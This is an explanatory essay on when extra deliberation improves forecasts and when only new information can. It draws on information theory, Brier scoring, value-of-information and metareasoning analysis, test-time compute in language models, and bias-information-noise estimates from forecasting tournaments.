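# Does more thinking time help when the missing ingredient is information?

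## What does it mean to say that thinking cannot supply missing information?

A problem is compute-limited when the available evidence determines the answer but someone still has to work it out. Finding the best move in a chess position is compute-limited, because the rules and the pieces on the board determine the answer, though working it out may take longer than anyone has. A problem is information-limited when the available evidence does not determine the answer, however well anyone uses it. An analyst asked whether a named government will fall by March faces this kind of problem, because many of the votes, quarrels and resignations that will decide the government's fate have not happened yet.

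Forecasting tournaments score people on such questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes one that the research arm of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. One question asked when Nouri al-Maliki would resign, lose a confidence vote or otherwise leave office as prime minister of Iraq. The possible answers were three consecutive periods, the last running from January to the end of March 2013, and a fourth option that he would still be in office after that. A forecaster in July 2012 could know Iraqi politics thoroughly and still not know which answer to pick.

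Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make a similar distinction in *Logical Induction*, with the example of a computer that runs a known program. If the program's output depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and "no amount of thinking in isolation" will reveal how the coin landed. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, the uncertainty is logical, and enough calculation removes it. Someone who has neither seen the coin nor done the calculation should say 50% in both cases, so the probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty they have. Standard probability theory leaves no room for logical uncertainty, because it requires a perfect reasoner to be as sure of any true statement about the digits of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners cannot meet that standard, so thinking can reduce their logical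 uncertainty.

Practical questions usually require both information and thought. The analyst may know the size of the government's majority and the names of the members threatening to leave it, but not have noticed that there are enough of them to end the majority. More thought would reveal this and might raise the forecast from 20% to 60%, but it would not raise it to certainty.

### Four uses of extra time

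Deliberation means that a person or machine reasons about evidence already collected, without gathering more. The returns to deliberation are the improvements in accuracy or decision quality from each additional unit of thinking time or computation. But extra time seldom goes to deliberation alone. Someone with another week to answer a question can use it in four ways.

| Use of extra time | The chess position | The government's survival |
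|---|---|---|
| Reasoning longer | Calculate more lines of play, and deeper ones | Go back over the same polls, seat counts and precedents |
| Trying again independently | Analyse from scratch several times and take the most frequent choice | Make several fresh estimates from the same file and average them |
| Searching for evidence | Look the position up in a database of past games | Read more reports, or telephone someone in the capital |
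| Waiting for events | Nothing on the board changes | Hold off until the coalition has voted on the budget |

Trying again works by reducing noise, the random variation in judgements that is unrelated to the outcome. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that independent forecasts often have uncorrelated errors, which should cancel when someone combines the forecasts. If the random errors are fully independent and of similar size, averaging four attempts halves the typical random error, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the attempts share. When the attempts come from different people, each may know something the others do not, so averaging can pool evidence as well as cancel noise. A gain from asking ten analysts therefore does not prove that one analyst would gain from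 ten attempts.

Searching and waiting both bring in evidence. A search finds facts that already exist, and more staff or faster machines can often shorten it. But if parliament has set a budget vote for the first week of March, the result won't be available before then, however many people or machines are working on the question.

Most studies of "thinking time" mix these uses. In the tournament study of 2015, Mellers and colleagues measured "deliberation time" as the time a forecaster spent on a question before entering a forecast, and they expected engaged forecasters to spend it researching and discussing as well as deliberating. Members of teams also shared news articles. Tests of AI mix the uses too. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems forecast world events while a simulated calendar advances, runs its systems by default at the highest reasoning setting. It also gives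 them software tools and a stock of news articles published up to the simulated date. A good score could come from reasoning, from searching, or from the news that arrives as the calendar moves. Unless a study holds the evidence constant, a reported benefit of thinking longer may come from reading more news, so interpreting the result depends mostly on telling the four uses apart.

### Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty

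Statisticians have an older, related distinction between aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from randomness in how an outcome arises, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions. A person might be equally unsure whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary answers the Swahili question, but even the best model of the coin toss can give only probabilities. On the usual account, more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

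Thinking cannot resolve all epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses a coin on Monday, writes down the result and seals the paper in an envelope. Before the toss, the uncertainty is aleatory. Afterwards it is entirely epistemic, because the result is fixed and the person who wrote it down knows it. But an outsider knows no more about the result on Tuesday than on Sunday. They should still put the probability of heads at 50%, and a year of reasoning would not improve that estimate, although opening the envelope would take a second. Uncertainty about the digit of pi is also epistemic, but the outsider could work out the digit by thinking.

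Epistemic uncertainty also differs from person to person. The University of Dundee's *Types of uncertainty* describes two players guessing a result that a third person already knows. If that person tells one player that the number is even, that player's uncertainty shrinks while the other's does not change, even though the event is over and is the same for both. Much of what the analyst lacks may be information that someone else already has. For example, a minister may have decided last week to resign and told nobody outside the family.

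The word "irreducible" is more misleading, because it sounds permanent. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that what counts as reducible depends on the setting. In their example, a learner has to sort items into two classes using a single measured feature. The classes overlap on that feature, so an item's class looks random in the overlap. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the apparent randomness. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats the roll of a die in the same way: it is deterministic given enough microscopic detail, and random only relative to models that omit that detail. Some randomness does belong to fundamental physical theory, according to the paper, and a richer model would not remove it, but political forecasters run out of evidence long before they reach that limit.

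Which uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on the date. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, model an event as the sum of all the signals that bear on it, past and future. The signals not yet available at a given moment make up the aleatory uncertainty at that moment. The answer to the question about the government may be very uncertain in January, but by 1 April the uncertainty is gone, even if nobody has thought any harder. Irreducible uncertainty is therefore what remains after perfect reasoning over all the evidence available at a given moment, and later evidence can still remove it.

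More evidence helps only if it comes from the right place, as Young (2026) proves with a simple case in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner can collect as many observations as it likes from region A, where each one is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit. It must then predict an observation in region B, where every observation equals the bit. After a million observations from A, the learner knows no more about the bit than it did at the start, whereas a single observation from B would reveal it. Young also shows that if only a small share η of the data comes from B, and those observations are slightly unreliable, the amount of data required grows in proportion to 1/η. On this argument, whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on both the uncertainty and the way of acquiring data. For the analyst, another hundred newspaper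 articles may be observations from region A, while one frank conversation with the wavering coalition partner is an observation from region B.

### Scoring a forecast

To compare the uses of time, we need a way to measure how good a probability was. The usual choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster puts the chance that the government falls at 75%, the score is (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if it falls and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it survives. Scores on this version run from 0 to 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time.

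Glenn Brier's original 1950 version adds the squared errors for every possible outcome, here both "falls" and "survives". The same successful forecast then scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores run from 0 to 2, and for any yes-or-no question they are exactly double those from the other version. Brier's version also works for questions with more than two possible answers, like the one about al-Maliki. Mellers and colleagues use it in their tournament study, where a forecaster who spread probability evenly over the options on every question would have scored 0.53.

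Studies use both scales, which are easy to confuse. A score of 0.25 is respectable on the scale from 0 to 2, but on the scale from 0 to 1 it is no better than always forecasting 50%. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues includes a worked example in which a forecast gives Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of remaining president of Syria. The chapter's formula adds both squared errors, which comes to 0.32 if he stays and 0.72 if he is ousted, but the results printed beside it are 0.16 and 0.36, the values on the scale from 0 to 1.

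The score can also be used to measure how much a missing fact would improve a forecast. In an example from Satopää and colleagues, a researcher tosses two fair coins and asks forecasters for the probability of two heads. Without more information, the best forecast is 25%, which has an expected score of 0.1875 on the scale from 0 to 1, and more thought cannot improve it. A forecaster who learns how the first coin landed will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and the expected score improves to 0.125. Now suppose the forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first coin. The forecasts again alternate between 0% and 50%, but the variation is now pure noise, and the expected score worsens to 0.25, so the forecaster would have done better to hear nothing. Careful reasoning might expose the mix-up and bring the score back to 0.1875, but the forecaster would still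 need the result of the first coin to reach 0.125.

### Thinking time for machines

With language models, researchers can adjust deliberation directly by changing test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, distinguish two ways of increasing it. In the sequential approach, the model reasons for longer before it answers. In the parallel approach, it tries the question several times independently, and a procedure combines the answers. Many models have a reasoning effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that controls how long they reason. Others accept a thinking budget, a target number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). With models that offer neither, researchers can add the word "Wait" whenever the model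 is about to stop, which is called budget forcing. None of these methods gives the model a new document to read. Its evidence in hand is still the question and whatever its parameters retain from training, and Zhao and colleagues argue formally that computation alone cannot add information about the answer beyond that. If the model also has a search tool, more effort may also mean more searching.

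The distinction matters for takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI would go from matching human researchers to far exceeding them, and how quickly the world would change as a result. If machines think a thousand times faster than people, progress speeds up by that factor only where thinking was the constraint. In a 100-day project with 90 days of reasoning and 10 days of waiting for an experiment, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the reasoning to about two hours. The experiment still takes 10 days, so the project finishes in about a tenth of the time. If reasoning took up only half of the 100 days, the project would finish in about half the time. Faster thinkers might also need fewer experiments or find quicker ones, and how far they could do so is a central dispute about takeoff.

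## What can thinking add to fixed evidence, and when is looking worth more?

An analyst who spends another month on a file still has only the evidence in that file. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, applies to this situation. It uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Mutual information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the amount a person gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If X and Y are unrelated, I(X; Y) is zero.

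Suppose that X is whether a government falls by the end of March, Y is the analyst's file, and Z is the forecast that the analyst writes after studying the file. The analyst has no contact with X except through the file, so the three form a chain, X → Y → Z. The inequality is then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The forecast cannot contain more information about the government's fate than the file does, even if the analyst rereads the file, summarises it or adds random choices to the analysis. The two contain equal information only if the forecast preserves everything in the file that bears on the outcome, so careful reading can at best avoid the losses that careless reading causes.

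Zhao and colleagues apply the inequality to a language model that has finished training and has no access to outside sources. Their chain has four parts:

true answer → trained model → transcript → final answer

The transcript contains every query that a procedure puts to the model and every response, including any probabilities the model reports for its candidate answers. This covers a single long train of reasoning as well as a hundred separate attempts followed by a vote. The proof takes the transcript one exchange at a time. Each query depends only on the question and the earlier exchanges, and each response depends only on the model and the query. After training ends, the true answer therefore has no further route into the transcript. With A for the true answer, M for the model, T for the transcript, R for the final answer and c for the question, the result is:

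I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

More computation makes the transcript longer and may bring more of the model's information into it, but it cannot add to that information, which training fixed.

### From bits to error rates

Fano's inequality converts a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) calls it the oldest and arguably the most versatile of information theory's tools for proving that no algorithm can reach a given goal. Zhao and colleagues use it for what they call arbitrary facts, such as a particular person's birthday, where nothing in the question favours one candidate answer over another. With m equally likely candidates, the bound is:

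probability of error ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m

If a model must choose among 1,000 candidates and learned nothing about the fact in training, the information term is zero and log 2 / log 1,000 is about 0.10, so the model will be wrong at least about 90% of the time, however long it reasons. The bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.9% of the time. It stays loose when the model has some information. If training had a 40% chance of teaching the model the fact outright and otherwise taught it nothing, it would supply on average about 4 of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify the right candidate. The bound would then fall to about 50%, while the true error rate would be about 60%.

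A related limit applies to a model that can decline to answer. If the model that learned nothing still answers 60% of such questions, it must get at least about 50% of all the questions wrong. Longer reasoning therefore produces more false statements if it makes a model more likely to answer but no more accurate. Zhao and colleagues also found this pattern in several of the models they tested.

The bound is weaker for other kinds of question. If one candidate is far more probable than the rest, a model can name it every time and usually be right. With only two candidates, as in the question about the government, the formula gives zero or less, so it rules nothing out. A forecast on a yes-or-no question needs a finer measure, such as the Brier score.

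### Conclusions that nobody has drawn

Mathematicians derive new theorems from axioms they already had. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other games, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, with the rules as its only data. A careless reading of the data-processing inequality seems to prove that such thinking is useless. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses these two examples to argue that the standard theory misses something, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already include everything AlphaZero learned, but any real observer has to compute it.

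In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) imagine a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they look like gibberish to everyone else. Xu and colleagues therefore measure usable information by how much the messages improve the best prediction a reader can make with the methods available to them. For a reader who understands ordinary language but cannot break codes, this improvement is close to zero before decryption and large afterwards. By this measure, computation can create usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds.

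The theorem of Zhao and colleagues is consistent with this. In the previous section's example of the 87,653rd digit of pi, the question determines the answer, so an ideal reasoner has no uncertainty for a model's stored knowledge to remove. Their general form of the Fano bound then gives a negative number, which places no limit on accuracy. They therefore restrict their conclusion to information-limited questions and expect more computation to help with compute-limited ones.

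Many questions require both knowledge and reasoning. Zhao and colleagues write the answer as A = f(c, K), where c is the question, K is the background knowledge it requires, and f is the reasoning that turns the two into an answer. In a science problem, K might be a physical law and f the calculation that applies it. Another attempt can help a model that knows the law but made a mistake in the calculation, but it won't help a model that never learned the law unless that model can derive it from something else it knows.

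More computation can also fail to help when computation is all that's missing, if the amount needed is too large to be practical. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off and change in steps according to a fixed rule. Given the starting state of a 64-cell row, a model had to predict its state after 48 steps. The starting state and the rule completely determine the result, so no information is missing. Under one rule the models soon predicted almost perfectly, under a second they improved slowly throughout training, and under a third they made no progress. The computation here went into training rather than answering, but the difficulty is general. Evidence can contain an answer that a given reasoner can't predict any better than a coin toss.

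### What each use of time does to a forecast

The analyst's forecast can show how much each use of time is worth. Suppose the best possible reading of the file gives a probability of 0.7 that the government falls by the end of March. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 1, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. No other forecast from the same file has a lower expected score.

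Now suppose the analyst overrates a few dramatic headlines and says 0.9. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. In general, if the evidence supports p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the loss from missing information, and the second is the loss from faulty judgement. Reasoning can reduce only the second. For this analyst the second term is 0.04, so perfect reasoning would remove that and leave 0.21.

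A new document can reduce the first term. For example, a memo from inside the coalition partner's headquarters might have a two-in-three chance of raising the probability from 0.7 to 0.95 and a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 0.2. These outcomes must average to 0.7, because if the analyst expected the memo to raise the probability on balance, the forecast should already be higher. The best expected score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 after an encouraging memo and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 after a discouraging one. The average is 0.085, an improvement of 0.125 over the best possible with the file alone. On average, the memo removes about 0.45 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty that the file leaves.

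The memo is worth three times as much as perfect reasoning here, but only because the analyst was already fairly close. An analyst who misread the file and said 0.2 would have an expected score of 0.46. Perfect reasoning would lower that score by 0.25, twice as much as the memo would lower a perfect reasoner's score.

Averaging independent tries reduces a different kind of error. Suppose a second analyst is right on average but erratic, and is equally likely to say 0.9 or 0.5. These forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2 around 0.7. This noise adds the square of that, 0.04, to the expected squared error, as much as the colleague who always says 0.9 adds. Averaging divides the added error by the number of tries, so four tries cut it to 0.01 and sixteen cut it to 0.0025. The first three extra tries therefore remove 0.03, while the next twelve remove only 0.0075. Averaging doesn't reduce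 the error from the colleague's steady 0.9, or the 0.21.

### When a better forecast changes nothing

People usually want a forecast to help them decide something, but a better forecast does not always lead to a better decision. Suppose the analyst works for an exporter that can buy protection against a fall in the currency. The contract gains $100,000 if the government falls and loses $150,000 if it survives. If the government has a 0.7 probability of falling, buying gains an average of 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $150,000 = $25,000, so the exporter should buy. Buying breaks even at a probability of 0.6.

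With a forecast of 0.9, the contract appears to be worth 75 when it is actually worth 25, but the exporter would buy it whether the forecast was 0.9 or 0.7. Correcting the forecast to 0.7 therefore improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 but adds nothing to the expected profit. If the analyst had instead said 0.5, an equally large error in the other direction, the exporter would have turned the contract down, and correcting the forecast would have been worth 25. Deliberation helps a decision only when it might move the probability across the point where the best action changes.

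The memo can do this. If it is encouraging, the exporter buys the contract, for an expected profit of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 150 = 87.5. If it is discouraging, buying would lose 100 on average, so the exporter does nothing. The expected profit from reading first is two-thirds of 87.5, or about 58, compared with 25 from buying at once. The difference, about 33, is the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. All of it comes from the one case in three where the memo prevents a bad purchase.

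| Use of extra time | Expected Brier score (0 to 1) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a steady 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.25 to 0.21 | 25 to 25 |
| Average sixteen erratic tries instead of using one | 0.25 to 0.2125 | 12.5 to just under 25 |
| Read the memo, starting from 0.7 | 0.21 to 0.085 | 25 to 58 |
| Learn the outcome before deciding | 0.21 to 0 | 25 to 70 |

The last row gives the value of perfect information, 70 − 25 = 45, the most any source could be worth to the exporter.

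Looking also takes time. Suppose each day of delay costs the exporter 5, because some of its sales go unprotected. The memo is worth 33, so waiting three days for it leaves a net gain of about 18, but waiting a week costs 35, which is more than the memo is worth. The value of waiting longer depends on what the memo contains. After an encouraging memo, learning the outcome would add only 7.5, which justifies up to a day and a half of further delay. After a discouraging one, it would add 20, which justifies up to four days if anyone will still sell the contract by then.

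The value of information can also change while the decision-maker waits. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a dissertation from the decision analysis programme at Stanford, treats loss of value (depreciation) and gain in value (appreciation) separately. The memo loses all its value to the exporter once the contract is no longer on sale. It may also become out of date if the coalition partner changes its mind after it is written.

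### Deciding when to stop thinking

Thinking takes time too, so the same calculation applies to it. Ronald Howard set out the theory of information value in 1966. According to the history in *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), two years later James Matheson extended the theory to computation, and I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the approach into what researchers now call rational metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason.

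The central quantity is the value of computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as the expected increase in the agent's utility from a computation, set against the cost in time or energy. In the simplest case, with one more step of thought to consider, it is:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after the step − value of the best action now − cost of the step

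The agent takes the step with the highest value and stops when no step has a positive value. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, tested an approximate version on the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method of looking ahead, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which lines of play to examine.

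In the exporter's case, suppose the analyst has a rough estimate of 0.7 but has not finished weighing the evidence in the file. Another hour of work has a two-thirds chance of raising the estimate to 0.8 and a one-third chance of lowering it to 0.5. At 0.8 the contract is worth 50, and at 0.5 the exporter would decline it, so the expected profit after the hour is about 33 instead of 25. The hour is worthwhile if it costs less than about 8. If the analyst were sure the new estimate would fall between 0.65 and 0.75, the hour would be worth nothing, even though it would make the forecast more accurate.

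Someone who looks only one step ahead can stop thinking too soon. Suppose the next hour will move the estimate to 0.8 or 0.6 with equal probability. Neither result would make the exporter reject the contract, so the hour has no value under a rule that considers one hour at a time. But from 0.6, a second hour might lead to 0.7 or to 0.5, and at 0.5 the exporter would reject the contract. A plan to work for one hour, and for a second only if the first leads to 0.6, raises the expected profit by 6.25. If each hour costs 2, the plan costs 3 on average and is worth following. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever more thought is worthwhile under the one-step rule, it is also worthwhile under the best policy. The reverse is often false, because it can take several steps of thought to change a decision.

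They also prove that the best policy's expected number of steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. Perfect information is worth 45 to the exporter, so if each step costs 1, the analyst should take at most 45 steps on average. This limit is loose for someone who can only reason, since no number of steps will reveal the outcome. An analyst who has already weighed the file perfectly should take no steps at all.

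The limit holds on average, not in every case. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between one option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulated trial of the second option costs a little. Whenever its successes and failures are equal, the evidence favours neither possibility, so another trial is worth exactly as much as the first was. Money already spent can't be recovered, so it doesn't affect whether to run another trial. Successes and failures are unlikely to stay level for long, but if they do, the best policy is to keep running trials, even though their total cost may exceed what the decision was worth.

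Deciding when to stop thinking also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that, with a good reasoner, perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because the reasoner would have found the same solution with less computation. In practice, people and programs use rough rules. One such rule, which follows from the exporter's case, is to ask before thinking further whether any plausible result would change the decision.

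### Reasoning about where to look

So far the example has treated reasoning and looking as competing uses of the same hour. The argument is weak here because deciding what to look at also takes reasoning, and the data-processing inequality applies only once no more evidence can be gathered. Zhao and colleagues point out that if a model can query an outside source, its information about the answer is limited by what the model and the source hold together. Reasoning then determines how much of the source's information reaches the transcript.

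Correcting the forecast from 0.9 to 0.7 was worth nothing while the exporter had only the file. Now suppose the exporter can buy the memo for 20. Its true value is about 33, so the exporter should buy it. But an analyst who believes 0.9 will expect a discouraging memo only about 17% of the time, when the true figure is 33%, and will calculate that even a discouraging memo would leave the probability at about 0.49, only a little below the break-even point. This overconfidence makes the memo appear to be worth only about 5, so the exporter refuses it. Correcting the forecast leads the exporter to pay 20 for something worth 33, so the same hour of reasoning is now worth about 13.

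An analyst can also use reasoning to find the useful source. Suppose the memo is one of a hundred unlabelled documents, the other ninety-nine are irrelevant, and each costs 2 to read. Opening one at random has an expected benefit of about 0.33, which is less than the cost, so the exporter should not do it. If the analyst can identify the memo by working out from the file which department would have written it, reading it is worth about 31 after its cost. In the terms of Young's proof, described in the previous section, the analyst has used reasoning to find region B.

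More evidence can also raise the value of thinking. In an example from Xu and colleagues, codebreakers have nothing to work on until someone intercepts the messages, and the intercepts are useless until someone decrypts them.

Zhao and colleagues report that extra effort raised a model's accuracy when it had a search tool but made no difference when it did not. They classify the case with search as compute-limited because enough information was available. But the model was gathering evidence as well as reasoning about it, so the gain came from both together.

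Language models do not automatically balance thinking and looking well. *CaRT* (2025) treats them as versions of one problem, because a model has to judge when it knows enough to answer, whether it is seeking outside information, for example by asking a patient another question, or reasoning further on its own. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), models had to choose between paying for more exploration and acting on what they had. They failed to choose optimally even in simple settings, whether they relied on prompts or on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Making them reason explicitly about the costs and uncertainties improved their decisions about whether to explore further, which gave better results for the money.

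Reasoning and looking can still be substitutes. Once the exporter has the memo, the analyst's original error makes no difference to the decision. Starting from 0.9, an encouraging memo raises the estimate to about 0.99, and the exporter buys. A discouraging one lowers it to about 0.49, and the exporter declines. Someone starting from 0.7 would make the same choices. An hour spent correcting the 0.9 would be wasted if the memo were free and already on its way.

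Good judgement about sources also doesn't help when no source exists yet. If the coalition has not voted, there may be no document to find, and the exporter can only act now or wait. If the exporter waits, the analyst can use the time to work out what the exporter should do after each possible result. If that analysis would otherwise take a week after the vote, doing it beforehand saves seven days of delay, worth 35 at the exporter's rate, even though it doesn't improve the forecast.

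## How much of forecasting error is missing information, and how much is faulty judgement?

The previous section assumed that the best reading of the analyst's file was 0.7, which made it easy to separate missing information from faulty judgement. With real forecasts, nobody knows the best reading. Satopää and colleagues therefore built the BIN model, which estimates bias, information and noise from the pattern of many forecasts on many questions.

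Their coin-toss example from the first section shows how the terms differ. Without any information, the right forecast for two heads is 25%. Bias is a consistent lean in one direction. A forecaster who wrongly thinks each coin has a 60% chance of heads will forecast 36% before seeing either coin. After seeing the first, they will forecast 0% if it is tails and 60% if it is heads, which averages 30%, still above 25%. Information, unlike noise, is variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcome.

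One forecaster can have both information and noise. Suppose the researcher reports two tosses, only one of which belongs to the pair that counts, and the forecaster believes both do. The forecaster says 100% after a report of two heads and 0% otherwise. These forecasts average 25%, so they have no bias. Their variance is 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome, which measures how far the two move together, is only 0.0625. That covariance is the information, and the other 0.125 is noise. On the Brier scale from 0 to 1, which applies to all the scores in this section, the expected score is:

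initial uncertainty − information + noise = 0.1875 − 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.25

The forecaster has a real clue and still does worse than someone who saw nothing and said 25%.

### The hidden variable behind the event

Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a large bias leaves little room for noise, and the two are hard to tell apart. The full model avoids this problem by working on a scale without limits. It treats the sum of all past and future signals about the event as a hidden quantity, Z*, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Z* follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean that depends on how often such events happen. If they happen 20% of the time, the mean is −0.84.

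Each forecaster has a reading of this quantity, Z, which is also normally distributed. The model defines its three terms by comparing the two:

- bias: μ = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- information: γ = Cov(Z, Z*)
- noise: δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

Information runs from 0 to 1, while noise has no upper limit. The forecaster then turns the reading into a probability:

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value, and 1 − γ is the variance that the unseen signals contribute. If the analyst's information, γ, is 0.36 and the reading is 0.4, the forecast is Φ(0.4 / 0.8), or 69%. If γ were 0.84, the same reading would give a forecast of 84%, because the remaining signals would be less likely to overturn it.

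### Estimates from the Good Judgment Project

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in the US intelligence tournament. They used yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and worded the outcomes so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Their main results concern forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. One analysis compared untrained people working alone with superforecasters, the top 2% of each year's forecasters, whom the project then put in teams. On 140 questions, the untrained individuals had an average Brier score of 0.19 and the superforecasters 0.08.

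The superforecasters' lower noise reduced their error score by 23.5% relative to the untrained group's, their lower bias by 15.0% and their additional information by 8.1%. Satopää and colleagues also calculated how much error separates forecasters from perfect accuracy. Across their comparisons, removing all noise would cut the error by roughly half, and removing all bias or supplying all the missing information would each cut it by about a quarter.

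These shares need careful reading because the value of fixing one fault depends on which others remain. In an extreme example from the paper, a forecaster with no information says 0% or 100% at random about events that happen half the time, and scores 0.5. If the forecaster gains full information but noise keeps the answers random, the score stays at 0.5, and removing the noise then cuts it to 0. Removing the noise first cuts the score to 0.25, and adding full information then cuts it to 0. Satopää and colleagues average over all possible orders, which attributes three-quarters of the improvement to removing noise and one-quarter to adding information.

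Averaging is a fair way to share out credit, but someone who can only deliberate has no choice of order. They can improve their judgement while their information stays the same. The published estimates, put through the model's formula for the expected score, show how far that would take them:

| Forecaster | Bias | Information | Noise | Expected score in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
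| The same, with full information but unchanged judgement | 0.36 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| The same, with perfect judgement but no new information | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| The same, with perfect judgement but no new information | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |

Perfect judgement alone would remove a little under half of the untrained group's expected error. The rest is due to missing information, whereas averaging over orders gives missing information a share of only a quarter. For superforecasters, missing information makes up about three-quarters of the expected error, so they have much less to gain from further thought.

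Deliberation can therefore be worthwhile even when a subject is unpredictable. The untrained forecasters had so much noise and bias that someone who said 20% every time, roughly the rate at which change happened, would have beaten them with a score of 0.16 (lower is better). The best evidence that people can remove some of this error without new facts comes from a tournament experiment that randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probabilistic reasoning. The tutorial advised them to consider how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, but taught them nothing about the subjects of the questions, such as Syria or bond yields. Among people working alone, the trained group scored 0.19 and the untrained group 0.21. In the model, almost all of the gain comes from lower noise and none from information. The experiment shows that better reasoning helps, but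 not whether longer reasoning does.

### Crowds and approaching deadlines

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2023) applies the model to different ways of combining forecasts from the same tournament. For untrained individuals 30 days before resolution, a simple average improved the expected score by about 0.07 by reducing noise. It also worsened the score by about 0.02, because it pulled forecasts towards 50% and discarded some information. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped only a little more.

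A simple average treats all disagreement as noise, even when one person disagrees because they know something the others don't. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also improved information, since a trader who knows more can profit by moving the price. But with superforecasters, the simple average did about as well as the more complex methods. Satopää and colleagues suggest that these forecasters may have been close to the limit of what they could learn from public information, which fits the small gain from perfect judgement in the table.

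Noise accounted for almost half of trained teams' advantage over trained individuals throughout the last 60 days before the deadline. Satopää and colleagues found that bias mattered more early in that period and information more later. Two months ahead, most people know equally little about what will happen, and many overestimate the chance of change. Closer to the date, news comes out and attentive forecasters use it. Superforecasters had little more information than ordinary trained teams at 60 days, but their advantage in information grew as the date approached. About ten days before resolution they briefly became more biased than those teams, apparently because some gave events a 0% chance when there was still a week left for something unexpected to happen. Satopää and colleagues suspect that these superforecasters were trying too hard to win.

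### How far to trust the split

The model's noise term includes more than random variation. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, so a forecaster who exaggerates every probability in the same way counts as noisy even if they would give the same answers tomorrow. The model also estimates a single bias for the whole group. If one member always overestimates change and another always underestimates it, their errors cancel out in the group's bias and appear as noise. Averaging their forecasts would reduce this error, but asking either of them again would not. So the estimate that half the error is noise doesn't mean that repeated attempts by one person would remove half the error.

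Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term might also absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out, although the model recovered the right values reasonably well from simulated data. It fits the tournament only roughly. It predicts scores of 0.25 for the untrained group and 0.13 for the superforecasters, but they scored 0.19 and 0.08. The superforecasters' score is even better than the 0.10 the model predicts for them with perfect judgement. Their error was about 58% lower than the untrained group's, compared with 47% in the model. When *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the same model to AI forecasters, the modelled and observed gains differed by only one or two percentage points. The tournament estimates support the claim that both kinds of error are large, but the exact proportions are less certain.

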